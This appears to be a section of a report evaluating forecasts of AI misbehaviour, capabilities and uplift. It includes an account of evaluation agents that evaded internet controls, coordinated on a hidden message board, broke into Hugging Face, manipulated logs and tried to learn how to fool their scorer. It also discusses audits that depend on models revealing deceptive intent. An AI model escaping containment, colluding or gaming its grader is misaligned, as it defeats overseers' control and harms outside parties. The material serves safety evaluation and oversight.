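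With α = 5% and M = 10, each type has an error budget of 0.5%, and the overall chance of error is at most 5% even if the types are related. For rare events, the number of cases in the sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ. A Poisson count with a mean of 20 falls below ten about 0.5% of the time, so Nθ has to be about 20. With 700,000 replies, θ is therefore about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000.

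The number of unknown types allowed for has little effect on the rate. Williams and colleagues allowed for ten, and allowing for only one would have lowered their rate from 2.9 to 2.2 per 100,000. Sample size matters far more, as a comparison with a 500-run evaluation shows.

| Sample | Cases the audit needs | Smallest detectable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 replies | 10 | 2.9 per 100,000 |
| 700,000 replies | 1 | 0.8 per 100,000 |
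| 500 runs | 10 | about 4% |
| 500 runs | 1 | about 1% |

When AISI told GPT-6 Astra not to use the internet, the model attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. An audit that needed ten cases could easily have missed this, so testers with only 500 runs should read every one. The rates in the two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because a run can last for hours and testers often choose conditions that make misbehavior more likely. A behavior that almost never appears in ordinary conversation may therefore be common in a stress test.

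The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Some behaviors spread from one agent to another and may not appear until thousands of agents are running at once, so no calculation based on 500 separate runs can rule them out.

### Testing the audit

The assumption that the audit finds every type with ten cases is harder to defend than the arithmetic. If an audit has a 50% chance of noticing each case, it will miss all ten about once in 1,000 times. If the chance is 10%, it will miss all ten 35% of the time. An audit may also miss every case for the same reason. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. If a model stopped doing that, the audit could miss every case, even if there were a thousand.

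So far, the evidence that the audit works is limited, according to Williams and colleagues: it would have caught one fairly common behavior, "calculator hacking", before the release of GPT-5.1. A stronger test would hide ten examples of each of many behaviors in the sample without telling the auditors. If they found all of 60 planted behaviors, the organizer could be 95% confident that the audit finds at least 95% of such behaviors. Even then, an audit that missed 5% of them would have a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten such behaviors. Planted examples may also be easier to spot than behavior nobody has imagined.

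The hypothesis applied only to the conversations that Williams and colleagues could sample. They excluded business customers, third-party software built on OpenAI's models, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. They also did not sample the agents that OpenAI was testing internally, which caused the most serious surprise of the summer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, running under reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and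 GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

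Three elements of the incident are useful for testing coverage: the agents left their test environment, coordinated, and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A fair test should use only documents from before July 8, when the agents set up the message board, because people who know the outcome tend to read it into older, vaguer warnings.

Some of those warnings came from outside OpenAI. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart described a misaligned model subverting its developer's internal security and transferring its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to an unmonitored server. Before the incident, the security company Irregular warned in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* that companies deploying AI agents may lack adequate controls if they don't consider the agents as possible attackers. On coordination, *Safety's second way*, an essay written after the break-in,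 traces theoretical discussion of groups of advanced AI systems back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the engineer Eric Drexler, but argues that threat models involving a single agent received much more attention.

OpenAI had seen more specific signs. Its technical report on the incident describes agents leaving notes for one another in May and reaching the internet without permission by May 26. An internal team noticed examples of both around then.

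| Element | Public statements before July 8 | OpenAI's own experience before July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the test environment | General: Barnett and Thiergart and Irregular | Specific: unauthorized internet access in May |
| Coordination among agents | General: theoretical work on groups of AI systems | Specific: notes in May, and a message board that responders saw in June |
| Interest in the scorer | Nearly specific: METR's June finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often and extracted a hidden answer | General: long experience of models gaming their tasks |

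If general statements count, public statements covered all three elements. If only specific ones count, they covered one or none, depending on whether the judges accept METR's finding. That finding included no prediction of an attack on another company or an effort to understand the scorer. These counts are minimums, since someone may still find an earlier and more specific warning. No statement in the table describes the whole chain, in which supposedly isolated agents organize themselves and break into an outside company to learn how their test is graded.

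The judges would also have to decide what happened. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to find out how the scorer would check them. They wrongly expected it to read their transcripts to see whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way. A forecaster who had predicted a break-in to steal answers would be right according to OpenAI, but wrong about the main motive according to Wijk and colleagues.

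### Guarding against hindsight

Claims of foresight made after an event, such as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, need careful checking. The article came out after the break-in, so its title cannot count as a prediction, and judges would have to find a dated warning and grade that. The article also reports OpenAI's disclosure that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The idea that a more persistent model might get through counts as a prediction only if someone wrote it down before July 8, even if it seems obvious now.

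People usually remember themselves as having foreseen more than they did, so admissions of surprise are more believable than claims of foresight. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she was wrong about when she joined the investigation. She had expected a few agents rather than 1,200, thought that reports of notes between them might be garbled, and assumed they wanted the answer keys. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help others, or to work so hard at manipulating their logs. She recalled these expectations afterwards, so nobody can score them.

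Coverage also depends on what judges count as a separate behavior. Counting her last two surprises separately would raise the total from three to five, and coverage would fall if nobody had named them specifically. Judges should therefore set rules for dividing an incident into behaviors before they look for earlier warnings.

The record suggests that OpenAI mainly failed to use what its staff had already seen. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to agents using a message board and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The next day, agents had a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the first board or understood its significance. Axios' *OpenAI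 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

On July 7, OpenAI could have asked its staff to record a prediction: "Now that we have closed this route, will agents find another way to exchange messages within a week?" Someone who thought the problem was a faulty service might have said 5%, and someone who thought the agents had learned to look for one another might have said 60%. That disagreement alone would have been a reason to wait.

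### Finding the cause of a miss

A wrong forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the threat model is wrong. Evaluators can work through the other explanations first, roughly in order of cost:

1. To check for bad luck, calculate how probable the result was under the forecast. Allow for noise in the forecast as well. If it rests on one case in 100,000 simulated replies, the true rate could easily be almost 5 per 100,000.
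2. To check the grader, have people relabel a sample by hand, including replies that the grader considered harmless.
3. To check whether the test was realistic, collect the openings of the new model's real conversations and run the model on them in the test. The users are now the right ones, so any remaining gap in the rate comes from the test.
4. To check whether users changed, run the same model in the same test on openings from before and after release, and compare the rates.
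5. To check elicitation, repeat the original test with the tools, budget and number of attempts that produced the surprise. If the model now succeeds, the testers hadn't tried hard enough.
6. If none of these explains the miss, find the step in the threat model that failed, revise it, and record a new prediction that the old version would get wrong.

Williams and colleagues used the two comparisons in steps 3 and 4 on their GPT-5.4 forecasts. If the forecast is F, the simulated rate on new openings is S and the real rate is R, then

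F/R = (F/S) × (S/R).

F/S measures the effect of the change in users' conversations, and S/R measures the effect of the unrealistic test. If F is 30 cases per 100,000, S is 15 and R is 30, the forecast is exactly right, but only because two twofold errors cancel out. An evaluator who investigates only misses would never find either error. In the GPT-5.4 study, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

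The July break-in had several causes. Agents had done similar things in May and June, so bad luck isn't a convincing explanation. The test was unrealistic in an important way, because many of its tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, so a test that gave them little time would have underestimated the danger. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Someone who had used the agents' behavior in products to forecast their behavior in the evaluation would have been badly wrong.

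Monitoring was another weakness. OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of agents doing internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs. When it looked back at a training run behind the main model, it found that the more serious kind of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply. The overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed fairly flat, so tracking only the total would not have revealed the rise.

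METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes would address that cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI attributes the misbehavior to training that sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings. This explanation is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not check it because the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI could test it by recording how much it expects the behavior to fall without those rewards, then training another model without them.

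### Following errors from one model to the next

A developer that repeats the exercise for each model can see whether its understanding is keeping up with its models. The comparison is fair only if the questions, grader and amount of searching stay about the same. Otherwise, coverage might fall just because auditors got better at finding unlisted behaviors. The developer should also compare its prediction errors with a baseline's each time.

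Williams and colleagues published forecasts and actual rates for nine categories of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, over three releases. The forecasts were off by a geometric mean factor of 1.4 for GPT-5.1, 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for GPT-5.4, so the error rose with the second release and then fell almost to its first level. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, which makes those two results weaker evidence than the one for GPT-5.4.

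It takes at least four models to distinguish a decline in forecast accuracy from noise at the usual 5% standard. If forecasts are not really getting worse, every ordering of the errors is equally likely, so the chance that errors rise with each new model is 1 in 6 for three models and 1 in 24, or about 4%, for four. Four models are enough only if the error rises every time. With five, one neighboring pair can be out of order and the result still meets the standard.

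Detecting a moderate decline reliably takes longer. Suppose the typical error grows by 20% with each model, and random variation around that trend has standard deviation s on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the estimated trend over n models is

s√(12/(n(n² − 1))).

For an 80% chance of detecting the decline with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the trend has to be about 2.5 times its standard error. The three GPT results suggest that s is about 0.22, in which case the developer would need five models. But three results are too few to estimate s well, and if s were twice as large, the developer would need eight. By the eighth model, the typical error would be 3.6 times what it was at the start.

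Changes in coverage are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 70%, judges would need about 62 observed behaviors before the fall and 62 after it. With ten behaviors per model, that means about six models before and six after. Williams and colleagues studied four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which spanned about seven months. At that pace, twelve models would take more than two years. A developer that waited for statistical proof of a decline would release many models in the meantime, while understanding them less and less.

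### What a poor record should change

Developers should decide in advance which results will trigger a response, and use a lower standard of evidence for less disruptive responses. Two increases in a row would happen by chance one time in six, which is too often to justify a delay each time but reasonable as a trigger for extra testing. Chan suggests that the severity of a regulator's response could depend on how much harm the model could do, although he thinks more research is needed on which responses are appropriate.

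Wider safety margins make sense when the list of behaviors is right but the forecast rates are often too low. In 24 of the 27 forecasts for disallowed content, the real rate was less than three times the forecast. A developer that can accept safeguards planned for too low a rate about one time in nine could therefore plan for three times the predicted rate. It would need a larger margin for other kinds of misbehavior, where Williams and colleagues made their worst error.

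A margin multiplies a forecast, so it can't help with a behavior that nobody listed. Poor coverage calls for broader testing and for safeguards that work against unforeseen problems. After the break-in, OpenAI said it would put several independent barriers around risky evaluations, audit models for new kinds of misbehavior, and build tools to shut evaluations down quickly. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

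A delay is justified when a miss involves severe harm and the developer can't explain it, even if it has happened only once. The next model may share the cause, and the developer can't know whether its planned fix will work. Once the developer has an explanation, it can record a prediction about the repaired model and resume if the prediction proves correct.

Delaying a release would not have prevented the July break-in, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that training and internal use could themselves lead to a loss of control. A developer with a poor record of predicting its models' behavior may therefore need to restrict or stop its own use of them. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, 12 days after the attack ended.

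## How forecasts of capability and uplift have turned out

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model scored about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, their forecast was about ten percentage points too low. They slightly overestimated how well models would recognize images altered to fool them.

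Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament made a similar mistake. Both the experts and the superforecasters, who had good forecasting records, predicted too little progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Later exercises cover more kinds of outcome, including uplift, which is how much better people do on a task when they have access to a model. Their results are more mixed.

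### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind hired eight superforecasters for *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, March 2024). In late 2023, they predicted when frontier models would reach certain critical capability levels, Google's term for the points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The forecasters mostly expected short timelines, with dates of 2025 or 2027 for some levels.

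Google's later safety reports partly resolve the forecasts for 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels by the middle of that year. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro. Any forecast that one of Google's own models would reach a critical level by then was therefore wrong.

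That doesn't settle the forecasts, because they were about frontier models in general and another company's model might have qualified. Google also changed its definitions of critical levels. In mid-2025, the critical level for help with cyberattacks required a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. By November, the level required enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google made a similar change for biological and chemical weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google's early-warning threshold in that area, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised one. Google writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so a forecaster has to predict Google's decisions as well as the models' abilities.

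A different problem with forecasts about the underlying tests is that developers may retire the tests before the forecasts can be scored. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 11 of 13 medium ones and one of 13 hard ones. By November, Google had retired those challenges because they added little to a newer benchmark. If someone had predicted when a model would solve half of the hard challenges, a judge would now have to run the old test again to score the prediction.

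Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the 12 hard challenges in the newer benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google then wrote 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Both models triggered the early warning for cyberattacks, but Google judged that neither had reached the critical level. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted rapid progress on the tests and still been wrong to infer that Google would declare a critical level in 2025.

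### Two sets of forecasts for agent benchmarks

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) predicts January 2026 scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution.

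Apollo first fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that rating to the benchmark score. The S-shape keeps the forecast below 100%. If *t* is the release date, the rating is *R* = *a* + *bt* and the score is 1/(1 + e^−(*c* + *dR*)), where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fitted to data from past models. Apollo chose this method after testing six approaches on past results from 38 models.

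Apollo made separate forecasts for low elicitation, using a simple scaffold, and high elicitation, based on the best published scores. RE-Bench had no published results with high elicitation, so Apollo made only a low-elicitation forecast for it.

Around the same time, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

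| Benchmark | Best score at time of survey | Apollo, low elicitation | Apollo, high elicitation | AI Digest median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | no forecast | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
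| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | no forecast | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

Where the second column has two values, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the best score rose.

Apollo's high forecast, which came from a formula with four fitted numbers, was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The 421 respondents had thought about AI for years but did no better on these two benchmarks. Their forecasts were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench.

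Developers usually optimize their agents before reporting a result, so the published scores can't properly test Apollo's low forecasts. A proper test would run the new models with Apollo's simple scaffold. The gap on RE-Bench between the forecast of 0.73 and the published score of 1.13 may come from better elicitation as well as better models. Apollo had expected models to reach the expert score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They reached it about a year early, which is within the interval, but the interval is so wide that this is only weak evidence of accurate forecasting.

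Apollo Research warned that its forecasts might be too low, because most of its data predated models trained to reason at length before answering. Its forecast for Cybench did turn out to be too low, but its forecast for SWE-bench Verified did not.

Epoch AI read some respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely mistakes. Some had a general sense that the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. The second group may have been right about the models' abilities and wrong only about what companies would disclose.

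The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect because early forecasts that were too low offset later ones that were too high, which makes its accuracy less impressive. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer. On the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% expected from good calibration. But everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so the 684 ranges provide only five tests of the group's calibration. The share of ranges containing the result varied from 70% to 87% across the benchmarks.

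### Flawed benchmarks

The respondents were clearly too optimistic on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes very rapid AI progress, also overestimated scores on it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment, reports that the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025 and that the best actual score was 74.5%.

Forecasts of 87% and 88% may have been impossible to reach through correct work alone, because some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might still have scored only about 84%.

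Epoch AI had doubted this explanation before the audit. Other analyses put the share of faulty problems between 5% and 10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the expected answer can pass a faulty test.

FrontierMath also had errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs it, released a corrected version that addressed those in 42% of the problems. The 40.7% result comes from the old version, and the forecasts might look more or less accurate on the new one. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, so the respondents were predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

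A high benchmark score can also be weaker evidence of capability than it seems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, better than the human experts' reference solutions, but Google DeepMind still found the model substantially below its early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The company had set this threshold above human performance because the benchmark's tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI.

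### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

AI Digest also asked about outcomes outside benchmarks. OpenAI gives its models a risk level in several areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each level would rise during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose, so the estimates had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. OpenAI removed a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April, so nobody could score that question.

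Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biological weapons. They may have, but the question was about OpenAI's classification, and a company can raise a risk level as a precaution before anyone has measured how much the model helps real people.

The respondents made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an old figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was $6.4 billion. If respondents had started from that figure and assumed revenue tripled in a year, which was at the upper end of what many of them assumed, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

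By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Their 80% ranges contained the result 58% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern, so they were more overconfident on both than on the benchmarks.

### The expert panel and time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute thinks this suggests that the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

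A reader who commented on the results pointed out that the section has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but not always the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore solved four more problems than the best earlier model, but only two that no earlier model had solved.

With 15 problems, luck matters a great deal. A model with a one-in-five chance on each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time. Forecasters were also predicting the best score by any model, and the best of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. They should have allowed for this, so the forecast was still a miss, but it is weaker evidence about the models than a jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

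In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

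The experts had in effect predicted that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to its average pace from 2019 through 2025. A simple trend line would have given about the same forecast. The survey stayed open for three days after METR's update, so some panelists may have seen the new result before they answered.

Their longer-term forecasts are harder to explain. At one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours around September 2027. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

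These questions may become difficult to resolve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had already had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating made its time horizon unreliable. If the best model in December cheats as often, the panel's forecasts could be hard to resolve for the same reason.

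### The Active Site trial

The forecasts above concern scores, dates or company decisions. Many threat models for biological weapons also depend on a language model helping novices do laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site tested whether this happens by randomly assigning 153 people to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models. It had several that were available in the summer of 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The participants had eight weeks, all the necessary materials and very little instruction.

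Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The trial was under way, but the forecasters had not seen any results.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

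If the groups were almost equal in size, the results correspond to five successes among 76 people with internet access only and four among 77 with language models. Counts this small can vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overestimate for the language-model group. If that group's true success rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The forecast for the internet-only group was not clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

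The trial provides weaker evidence about uplift. The results count against language models raising the success rate by more than about seven percentage points, but they are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the rate to almost a threefold increase. The median forecasts imply that language models would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out. For a threat model, this uncertainty matters more than the error in the absolute numbers, because if few novices succeed without help, a doubling adds only a few successes per hundred people but still doubles the number who could carry out that part of an attack.

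The choice of measure also affects which forecasters did best. Superforecasters were clearly closest to the two success rates, but their median forecasts imply that language models would double the rate. The virologists' median forecasts imply an increase of only a third, which is closer to the slight decrease that occurred. The two groups expected similar increases in percentage points, at eight and ten. The virologists seem to have gone wrong mainly by overestimating what novices can do without a language model, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn.

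The comparison between groups is also uncertain because none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was significant at the usual 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled their data, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. They consider this ordering robust, but it may have changed in up to a quarter of the samples. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

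The trial and the 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, are together modest evidence for including superforecasters in this kind of exercise, but they aren't a reason to leave out the experts. On the AI panel, the two groups usually give similar answers, and when they differ, experts tend to expect more progress. The time-horizon forecasts are an exception: superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark two years earlier than experts did.

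### What the trial did to views of outbreak risk

Before they saw the results, the forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. To count, the outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

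Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

These are small changes given how wrong most people had been about the trial. One explanation is that laboratory help for novices plays a minor part in the forecasters' threat models, since an accident in a professional laboratory would also count as a human-caused outbreak. The forecasters may also have expected later models to be more helpful than those in the trial. Those who predicted the trial's results most accurately gave only slightly lower estimates of outbreak risk than everyone else.

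Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of them succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Recording these answers makes it harder for forecasters to claim later that they had always expected a bad result, or that it doesn't matter.

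They also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the group with language models was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, which suggests that many people started from the 5.2% they had just seen. The 5.2% came from about four successes. Even if the true rate in 2026 were 7%, a trial of the same size could easily produce a result from 1% to 13%.

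Google DeepMind considered the trial's preliminary results when it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for biological and chemical weapons, although the participants had used an earlier Gemini model. If later models help novices more, developers that keep relying on the old result will underestimate the risk.

### A virology test and a trial with programmers

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published forecasts from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters, including when AI would reach a set level on a test of virology knowledge. Most reportedly expected this to happen around 2030, but a model had already reached that level in early 2025. Forecasts in the same field that year erred in the opposite direction on laboratory work, predicting far more successes than occurred.

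This study showed that a model could answer difficult questions, but not that a person using the model could do the work. Epoch AI nonetheless appears to cite it as evidence that forecasters underestimated uplift. The Active Site trial measured whether people using a model could do the work, and found no improvement.

METR found a similar gap among programmers. In 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts expected reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

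In a February 2026 follow-up, METR instead estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and that newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both differences could be due to chance. METR also considered the data unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. As a result, the estimates probably understate how much time AI saved. Forecasts of a large time saving were wrong about early 2025 but may have been more accurate a year later.

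### Do forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate effects?

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate how well models will do on tests and overestimate how much they will affect people. The results for AI research itself conflict with one another.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its team had not expected a substantial effect, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters seem to have underestimated a real-world effect, though METR's finding relies partly on an index that combines benchmark scores, so it may also be another case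 of models doing better on tests than people expected.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that agents succeeded only on much shorter tasks than METR's time-horizon trend implied. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Agents might still speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks quickly and cheaply, even if they can't finish long projects alone.

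| | Forecasts too low | Forecasts about right | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro, the virology test | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | Altered images, SWE-bench Verified |
| Effects on people and the economy | AI companies' revenue, research speed at Anthropic | | Novices' laboratory success, programmers' time savings in early 2025, public concern |

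Forecasts were too low on seven of the nine tests where they clearly missed. If errors in either direction were equally likely, seven or more out of nine would be too low about 9% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because the nine results are not independent. One of the two forecasts that were too high, for SWE-bench Verified, may have missed because of a problem with the benchmark.

Accuracy also depends on who makes the forecast. People who expect very fast progress can overestimate it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They were judging their own scenario and could combine the measures in several reasonable ways, but every way gave a pace below 100%. They also concluded that AI was speeding up software research less than they had thought when they wrote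 the scenario. But AI Digest's respondents, who were also optimistic about progress, made much better benchmark forecasts than the experts and superforecasters of 2022.

Forecasts of effects on people and the economy were too low for revenue and research speed and too high for the other three outcomes, so there is no general pattern. The claim that forecasts overestimate these effects holds only for randomized trials of individual performance. There are only two such trials, and two errors would point in the same direction half the time by chance.

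The two kinds of forecast could also err differently for ordinary reasons. A benchmark forecast is usually about the best score by any model, which rises whenever one company does something unexpected. A trial measures the average result for people using models fixed at the start, and some of those people may use them badly. When hardly anyone succeeds at a task, a forecast can also be too high by much more than it can be too low. The virologists' forecast for the group with language models could be 35 points too high, but no forecast for that group could be more than about five points too low.

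If the pattern does hold, threat models need separate predictions for the model's ability and for what people can do with it. Suppose an evaluator gives a 20% chance that the next model will pass a virology test, and a 50% chance that a model that passes will greatly help novices. The chance of both is 10%. If the right figures were 80% and 12.5%, the chance of both would still be 10%, so scoring only that number would not show that both estimates were badly wrong. The evaluator would be unprepared for the model to pass, and might then restrict it far more than the danger justified.

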